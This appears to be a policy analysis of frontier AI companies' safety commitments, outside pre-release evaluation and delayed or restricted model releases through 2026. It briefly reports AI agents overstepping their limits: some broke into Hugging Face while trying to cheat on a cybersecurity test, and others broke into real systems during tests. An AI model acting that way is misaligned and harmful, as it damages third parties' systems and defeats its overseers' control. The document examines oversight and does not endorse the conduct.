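Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing serious steps like pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without any way to measure them.

An outsider can test a company's promise only if they can describe something the company might do that would break it. Suppose Halden AI writes that it "may consider" a pause if a model's risks are "severe". Its testers then find that a new model is good at breaking into company networks, and Halden releases it anyway. Halden can answer that it did consider a pause, or that the risk was not severe. Pausing would have kept the promise too. Since no decision could break the promise, Halden's perfect record of compliance is not evidence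 that the promise restrains it. The promise's depth is also undefined, because the wording doesn't specify any conduct to compare with what Halden would have done anyway.

Halden could have promised not to release any model that lets outside testers break into more than two of ten practice networks. Anyone with the test results could then check whether it had kept the promise.

A framework can include quantitative thresholds without committing the company to use them. xAI's framework, for example, describes its thresholds as ones the company "may utilize". Meta made a firmer commitment in the framework that METR quotes, writing that "we will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. But the promise is less demanding than it appears because Meta itself decides whether the risk can be reduced.

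Some vagueness can be justified. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. A company that had written a precise threshold in 2023 might well have chosen the wrong one. But a company can admit uncertainty and still commit to a default. In its 2025 policy, for example, Anthropic promised to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it.

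### How Anthropic's pause pledge changed

Companies also rewrite their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker over time without clear justification, and noted that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat unless the company publishes a log of changes and its reasons for them. Anthropic publishes one, so changes to its policy are the easiest to track, and a company that disclosed less about its revisions might look better than it deserves.

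The early changes were small. Anthropic (2026) admits on its page of past versions that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days later than its policy allowed. The next version, in October 2024, extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic gave the plausible reason that the short interval led to rushed, lower-quality testing. The change also meant that the same delay would no longer break the rule.

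In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to that danger. Even if this is right, the company eased the requirement just before the standard took effect for the first time, in the same month.

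Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made a much larger change. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. PC Gamer quotes the 2023 wording, and the table shows how the pledge changed.

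| Version | Anthropic's wording on stopping |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind |
| 2.2, May 2025 | A commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" adequate safeguards are in place |
| 3.0, February 2026 | If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
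| 3.4, July 2026 | The same clause, and in other cases Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" |

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It also promised to disclose more, including a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal oversight body, must both approve the report.

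These duties could embarrass Anthropic, and they may require more regular work than a pause pledge that never took effect. But Anthropic had promised under the old policy to stop if it thought a model too dangerous and couldn't make it safe, while the new policy allows it to publish that judgment and continue.

The April 2026 revision clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, which any company can do without a policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026 uses the phrase "would strongly consider", which expresses a somewhat more encouraging attitude than "may consider". But under either wording, Anthropic could release any model without breaking its commitment.

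### Duties that depend on competitors

Anthropic still has two commitments that could require it to delay a model, and both depend on its competitors. It will delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay, if necessary, to match its competitors' safety, provided it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk of catastrophe.

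Neither of the first two clauses applies in a close race where even one serious competitor is careless. A pause pledge would matter most in that situation, which is probably also the most likely one. A third clause covers safety measures that a competitor has adopted and Anthropic could copy at similar cost. It requires "significant effort" but not necessarily any delay.

A company that conditionally promises to hold back if others do gives them a reason to hold back too. Similarly, in the trade model of Downs and colleagues, countries keep their tariffs low because their partners will retaliate if they don't. But a conditional promise works only if companies can verify each other's conduct, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply.

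OpenAI had added its own competitor clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, though it had previously promised not to release anything above "medium risk". The Decoder described a narrower exception, under which OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk does not rise. OpenAI presented the revision as a tightening, promising "stronger requirements" for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

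The proviso about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, and OpenAI itself judges whether a release meets it. If a rival is already selling a dangerous model, a second one with similar abilities may add little to the total danger, so OpenAI could satisfy the proviso with a model it would once have refused to release.

Competitor clauses can weaken standards even if every company keeps its promises. Suppose Halden and its rivals each promise to release nothing more than 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest model already on the market. If they take turns and each release reaches that limit, the risk they accept more than doubles after eight releases. Stelling and colleagues warn of this collective weakening and found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors.

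OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a rival's release in 2026 doesn't move the threshold, although the release may change how OpenAI responds when a model crosses it. But Meta defined its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On one reading, a model no longer meets that definition once a competitor's model offers the same help.

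### Why companies withdrew their pledges

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing conditions about competitors. Its reviewers called this moving the goalposts. That phrase, "weakened or voided", covers different kinds of change, from a new exception in OpenAI's framework to the removal of Anthropic's general pledge, but both companies' published wording supports the finding.

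Critics think the companies made pledges when they were easy to keep and dropped them once keeping them became difficult. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

Anthropic's main defence is that one careful company can't make the world safe by pausing while others continue, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It added that governments had moved slowly, and that some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later models might be impossible for one company to implement. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently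 not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition".

Earlier versions of the policy had warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A careful reader in 2023 could have known that the pledge was conditional, but Anthropic called it a public commitment, which encouraged people to think it was unconditional.

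The timing supports the critics. Competition and weak regulation were not new in February 2026. Trump had returned to office more than a year earlier, and Anthropic had kept its pledge through two revisions since then. The models had changed more recently. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, and two weeks later it replaced the policy.

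"Began to cost something" is slightly too strong. Crossing that threshold would have required a written safety case and a security standard that Anthropic had already put in place for some of its models, so it might not have forced a pause. The most demanding requirements came at the next levels, where the old policy called for protection against theft by states. Anthropic openly said that it was restructuring the policy before reaching those levels, and that the situation it feared, pausing while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen. Both sides therefore largely agree that Anthropic expected the pledge to become very burdensome and removed it beforehand, but they disagree about whether a responsible company should have done so.

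When judging restraint, the motive matters less than the result. Anthropic, the company with the best-rated framework, made an unconditional promise to pause, then removed it before facing the situation it was written for. This is strong evidence against relying on such promises when a company can rewrite them alone. The deletion is also some evidence that the promise had depth. A company has little reason to remove a clause that would never constrain it, so Anthropic's managers evidently thought this one might.

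The pledge may also have restrained Anthropic before 2026. The company claims that it developed better filters against dangerous requests in order to comply with its policy, and could do so at reasonable cost. If it would otherwise have released its models without them, the policy worked for as long as compliance was affordable. Other companies have since introduced similar filters for biological weapons. They may have copied Anthropic, as it suggests, or perhaps any large developer would have built such filters by then.

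The Seoul commitments had no visible power to prevent the change. They allowed companies to revise their approach if they gave reasons, and Anthropic gave its reasons at length. But the promise to stop "in the extreme" had no exception for a company with a rival close behind. Anthropic had linked its 2025 policy to the commitments, but the introduction to version 3.0 doesn't mention them.

OpenAI's next revision will be another test of the critics' view. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, after it had determined that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattack capabilities. The 2025 text requires safeguards for a model at that level even during development. If the new text requires less at the critical level, OpenAI will have relaxed a burdensome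 duty just as it came into force. If it requires as much or more, and doesn't let OpenAI avoid the duty by citing a rival, the revision will be a counterexample to the critics' view.

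## Access for outside evaluators before release

Pre-deployment access lets an outside body test a model before its release. It is one of the few promises since 2023 that someone other than the developer can confirm, because the outside body knows whether it was given access. By contrast, a company can rewrite its safety framework without involving outsiders.

### What the companies promised at Bletchley

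In June 2023, before the Bletchley summit, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to new models, as Morrison reported at the time. According to TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety*, Sunak had met the three chief executives in person, turned the conversation from economic opportunities to risks, and got each of them to agree to the access.

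Ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI, attended the session on testing at Bletchley in November 2023. In the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they and the governments "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. It calls for tests before and after deployment but sets no deadline and doesn't commit any company to hand over a model. It also gives governments a role in testing models developed "within their countries", which for most of these companies meant the United States.

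British officials described the outcome in firmer terms. The UK government (2023) announced that countries and companies had agreed a "ground-breaking plan". In a statement to the UK Parliament, ministers welcomed commitments from companies to let the new institute test frontier models before deployment. By February 2024 the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, had written that companies agreed governments should test their models before release, according to a China Daily article relaying a Financial Times report. The companies may have promised more in private, but nobody has published a firmer text, and it is hard to name a company action that would clearly break the published one.

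The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, gained access to models slowly. It announced in February 2024 that it had started pre-deployment testing, as Politico's *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024) noted. By that spring it had disclosed a test of one frontier model before deployment and claimed "real engagement" from the leading companies. Press reports were less positive, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Shortly before the 2024 election, a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, reports that the committee wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused.

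In November 2024, officials said that the UK AI Safety Institute had tested 16 models in its first year (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). Some of those tests probably took place after release, because the institute had run an exercise in April on models that were already public.

### The tests since 2024

In June 2024 the British institute tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with its American counterpart. A forum commentary, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, infers that the access was as shallow as possible, since Anthropic would otherwise have advertised it. Google DeepMind had let some outside groups turn its safety filters down or off. With the filters on, a tester who sees only refusals may miss a dangerous ability that users later find a way to reach.

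In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the institute's access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements, but NIST did not announce any requirement that the companies adopt the suggestions or wait for them before releasing a model.

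The two institutes then tested models together. They began with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms the joint test and adds that METR assessed the model separately.

OpenAI's o1 followed on 5 December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives the length of access only as "a limited period". The institutes tested the model's abilities in hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and found it roughly level with four earlier models apart from some extra skill in one branch of cybersecurity. The version they tested had trouble using software tools, and NIST warned that a better-optimised one might score higher. The institutes gave OpenAI the findings before release and published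 a report 13 days after it, though the British institute kept its biology results private. NIST reported no change to the model, its safeguards or its release date, but the findings gave OpenAI little reason to make one.

In 2025, companies differed in whether they gave outside evaluators access before release. OpenAI stated in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final launch candidates. It named both government institutes among the outside bodies it worked with. Google DeepMind gave the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model in March, as the company later told TIME. London-based DeepMind was one of the three companies that had made the June 2023 promise.

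From May 2025 OpenAI gave the British institute much deeper access, this time to test OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), the institute had access to prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the systems that monitor users. The two teams met roughly weekly through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, tightening enforcement and retraining some of its filters.

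The American institute, by then called CAISI, also had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but it tested the product by attacking it after release. It found two serious security flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. The fixes made users safer but came too late to affect the decision to launch.

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's unedited reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

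The British institute worked on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The Next Web reported that the institute tested Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, and published results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the rollout began. OpenAI had evidently built those filters before the institute tested Astra without them, so their presence in the public version is not evidence of the institute's influence.

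NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days to evaluate Astra, but that SecureBio got four, after it had already narrowed its assessment. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

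### A scale of access

These cases differ so much that "the model had outside testing" means very little by itself. The table sorts them by what the evaluator could do and what resulted from the testing.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| No access | The unnamed developers whose models the British institute could not get in 2024 |
| Access after release | Gemini 2.5 Pro and the British institute |
| Brief access before release | GPT-6 Astra and SecureBio, four business days |
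| Deep access before release | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, when the British institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards |
| Findings that altered the release | The same tests, in so far as OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before launch |

Only the last row bears directly on restraint, because it covers what the developer did after giving outsiders access. The other rows cover what the developer let them see. Suppose Halden AI gives an institute eight weeks with its next model and every document it asks for. In the sixth week the institute reports a serious fault, and Halden launches on the planned day without fixing it. Halden provided excellent access but gave up only some staff time. If a tester with three days had found the same fault and Halden had postponed the launch by a month, it would have shown considerable restraint despite providing poor access.

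Releasing a model unchanged doesn't prove that the test was useless, however. The model may have passed, as o1 more or less did. Or Halden may have fixed the fault before testing because it knew the institute would look for it. That would be a real effect of the testing, but no test report could show it.

Access also carries some risk for the developer, since secrets may leak and tests can go wrong. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models' activity went beyond the intended limits of a test. A developer that grants access reluctantly is therefore restrained a little, but much less than one that delays a finished product.

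OpenAI's biological safeguards are the most likely example here of outside evaluation changing a release. The institute found faults and OpenAI fixed them, and at least some of this work happened while the safeguards were still prototypes. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have found the faults without the institute. OpenAI spent more than 5,000 hours on other campaigns to test its safeguards, and those testers might have found some of the same faults. They would probably have missed others, because the institute had inside information that made its work much more efficient.

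The institute probably made the products safer. But OpenAI wanted to find the faults, and it described the work as continuous and not tied to any particular launch. It reported no lost sales or delays. This is good evidence that the institute influenced OpenAI, but weak evidence that it restrained the company.

### Tests without a list of releases

Counting tests is misleading without also counting the releases that weren't tested. If an institute tests 8 of the 10 models released in one year and 12 of 40 in the next, its total rises by half while its coverage falls from 80 to 30 per cent. The 16 models the British institute tested could be nearly all of the important releases of its first year or a small part of them.

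The developers also choose which models to submit. If they submit the ones they expect to pass and skip testing when rushed, the untested models will tend to be the more worrying ones, and readers will be able to infer little about them from a long list of clean results. A better record would list every release by every developer, including minor updates that add major abilities, and mark those that no outsider saw beforehand. It would include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which a count of pre-release tests leaves out.

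### Why a developer might want to be tested

Government testing gives companies expertise they would otherwise have to hire or do without. The American institute had help from the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and other agencies for its o1 tests. OpenAI says it collaborates partly to gain access to governments' national security expertise. British officials similarly said that companies had come forward because the institute was "world leading". If that is why companies take part, they are accepting a useful service and would probably accept less of it when it becomes inconvenient.

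Testing is also good for a company's reputation. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it hopes outside tests will foster trust. Altman announced early access for the American institute in 2024, soon after Jan Leike, a former safety researcher, accused OpenAI of breaking a promise to devote 20 per cent of its computing power to safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in its July 2026 Index, partly for the company's "diverse engagement with external testing".

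Governments also buy models, and an agency may be more willing to buy one that another part of the government has examined. OpenAI doesn't list this among its reasons, but someone in its sales department has probably thought of it.

Without the institutes, developers would probably still have invited some private evaluators, as they do now, so the no-regime baseline includes some outside testing. The institutes' contribution is whatever they add to that baseline, such as classified knowledge and staff whom the developer doesn't choose.

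The institutes claim to have made products safer, but not to have held any back. Britain's AI Security Institute says it works with developers to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their security. NIST credits CAISI's research and evaluations with "concrete security improvements" at OpenAI and Anthropic. As evidence, both the AI Security Institute and NIST refer readers to blog posts by the two companies. In its post, OpenAI reports the British institute's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. Their agreement is some evidence, since either could have objected, but the institute depends on OpenAI for access and OpenAI benefits from the institute's praise, so neither has much reason to publicise a finding that OpenAI ignored.

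### Evaluators who depend on the companies

Private evaluators are in a similar position. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the law to require outside evaluations, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He seems to be right about timing, since SecureBio had four days with Astra, and about publication, since OpenAI approved METR's post.

METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free access to models and the computing power to run them. It has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees and that some of its people have close personal relationships with company staff. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary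 expertise will probably have met during their careers.

METR has criticised Anthropic despite depending on it for access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report and concluded that it did not adequately support the claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This counts against the theory that critics lose their access, but it is only one case, and the report covered a model already on sale. An evaluator might find it harder to publish the same judgment a week before a launch.

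### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing in the last two weeks before release also comes too late for some dangers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated, spending six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

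In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic started with the consulting firm Accenture, an awkward choice because the two companies already had a joint business selling Anthropic's products. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic also pays for the evaluation. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

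The arrangement with METR, announced in mid-October, is much closer to the pledge. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic can't block what they publish, but it can ask them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may tell the public if it thinks a removal was unjustified. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* adds that evaluators must not own shares in the developer or take its funding, a requirement Accenture would not meet. METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access. SecureBio, for example, is on a lower tier and needs Anthropic's permission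 to publish.

Anthropic has therefore done most of what Amodei promised, with one evaluator. Six people may not be enough, however. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. METR has since published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, but it was already reviewing such reports before it had staff inside the company.

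OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, as CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports. OpenAI disputed this. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with four organisations:

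- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against the company and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. OpenAI concedes that this is narrower than METR had proposed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
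- Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI's agreements give the outside assessors real access to unreleased models, training data and staff, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls it "nothing like employee level". That description fits the terms. The engagements are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which staff they can speak to. None of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mowshowitz still welcomes the agreements as a first step, since OpenAI signed them voluntarily.

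Both pledges came before the White House accord of 29 September, so the accord did not cause them. It may have made it easier for OpenAI to weaken its pledge, because the accord's clause on auditors doesn't specify employee-level access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI announced its four agreements, it said they supported its commitments under the accord. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise in that announcement. If the accord gave OpenAI a lower standard to meet, its effect on access was negative. But OpenAI might equally have offered the same terms without the accord, since employee-level access is a lot to grant.

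Embedded evaluators could in principle learn why a company released a model when it did, which outsiders almost never can. Apollo's terms show that publishing this may be hard. Apollo can't use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. An employee's account of a meeting about a launch date would often fall under this rule. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their first project with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

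## Delayed, restricted and cancelled releases

A delayed release looks like much stronger evidence of restraint than a signature or a published framework, because a developer that holds back a finished model loses sales and perhaps its lead over rivals. But companies delay products for many reasons unrelated to governance. For now, outsiders can mostly look only at what a company gave up, though evaluators working inside the companies may eventually be able to explain why a model came out when it did.

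Until recently there were hardly any cases to examine. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (August 2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its models because of hacking risks. In 2026, three companies made at least ten decisions to delay, restrict, pause or cancel something, mostly because of the harm their models could do to other people's computers.

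### Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and chose not to offer it to the public. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave access to a consortium called Project Glasswing. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the members were to use the model to strengthen existing software against attack, and they included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic announced no plan for a commercial release.

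On 9 June Anthropic released a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, to everybody. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the launch came less than three months after Anthropic had found no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on safeguards against hacking in the last month before the launch by moving staff from other teams. A version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, went only to a small group of trusted partners. The same division continued in September, when Fable 5.1 went on general sale while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* later announced a price cut.

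Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales, although nobody had ordered it to. Its general pause pledge can't be the reason either, because it had removed that pledge in February. The reason was probably the danger itself, since Anthropic would have taken much of the blame if criminals had used the model.

Computing capacity may have mattered too. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July after an interruption, it let most subscribers use only half their weekly allowance on the model for the first week, and charged extra after that. This suggests the model was expensive to run. If Anthropic couldn't have served Mythos Preview to everyone in April, it gave up less by withholding it.

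### Two launches that the US government held back

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government used export-control law to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

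Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach the full hacking abilities of the more powerful model. Anthropic replied that older and weaker models, including some of its competitors', could find the same flaws. It also reported that CAISI, the American testing office, had examined the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic is right, the government held back a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of a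 minor risk.

The cause of the Fable 5 suspension is clearer than in any other case. The model was already on sale, so we know Anthropic would have kept selling it without the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it was complying with a legal directive it disagreed with. It also argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt all new releases.

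To get the controls lifted, Anthropic built a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. According to DW, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look actively for security risks. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help with the tests, and computing power to run them. Anthropic says some of these commitments are new and others cover work it was already doing, so the agreement partly formalised existing practice, despite the pressure under which it was reached.

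Two weeks after the order, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies on 26 June and made it generally available on 9 July, after CAISI had tested it.

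When OpenAI launched the GPT-5.6 preview, it wrote that it was limiting access at the government's request and that this should not become "the long-term default". Altman told employees much the same, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's own framework doesn't explain the limits, because the company had rated the model below its critical threshold for hacking.

The model's general release therefore came 13 days after the preview, but OpenAI would probably have used some of that time anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had planned two more weeks of testing by human attackers before launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had also known it might need to release the model in stages, but had not expected such severe restrictions. Without the government's intervention, OpenAI would most likely have launched gradually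 to many more customers, so the intervention had an effect, but a smaller one than 13 days of lost sales.

A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed anyone's approval, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). That matches Trump's June order, which rules out compulsory licensing. But OpenAI had just seen the same government force a rival's model off the market in one evening, which made a request from that government hard to refuse.

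The limited release of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that part of the patchwork restrained a developer. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI linked the limited release to the June order. But the list of approved customers went beyond the order, so OpenAI was responding at least as much to the government's power as to its written rules. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called the result an "ad hoc regulatory environment".

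### Training pauses after the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI took several steps after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July:

- Straight after the attack, it stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more secure way to run code fairly quickly.
- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.
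- It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.
- From 7 August, it paused internal work on its next model, Astra, wherever that work did not meet stricter security rules.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company does not estimate the cost of the delays, but it estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it monitors. Unlike a two-week pause, this extra use of computing power continues for as long as the monitoring does. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety.

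OpenAI gave two explanations on the same day. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). But Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* reports that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, said everything the company was doing was meant to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again. OpenAI's written statement cites both the attack and early evidence that Astra had reached the critical threshold. Fortune adds that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at that threshold while it worked out further protections.

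The dates help to separate the two causes. OpenAI concluded only on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had stopped the riskiest research runs long before then, so the finding can't have caused that first step. The framework better explains the rules specific to Astra. From 7 August OpenAI monitored all use of Astra with tools, but it required this for other advanced models only in training and tests. Astra had played no part in the attack, so the attack alone doesn't explain why OpenAI treated Astra more strictly.

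On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and on 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported another such case from its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company then suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly suspended its own, and paused some of the riskier training for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August. Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause.

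OpenAI's framework included a pause commitment, while Anthropic had dropped its general pause commitment six months earlier. Yet both companies paused part of their training for a few weeks that summer. Models from both had attacked real systems, which explains the pauses better than either framework does. Anthropic may also have paused partly because OpenAI did, but that would not make the frameworks any more important.

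The British institute contributed by reporting one of the incidents. OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident also contributed by leading Anthropic to search its records and find the three cases. Testing and disclosure can therefore lead a company to pause when no commitment requires it, though the company still decides whether to stop.

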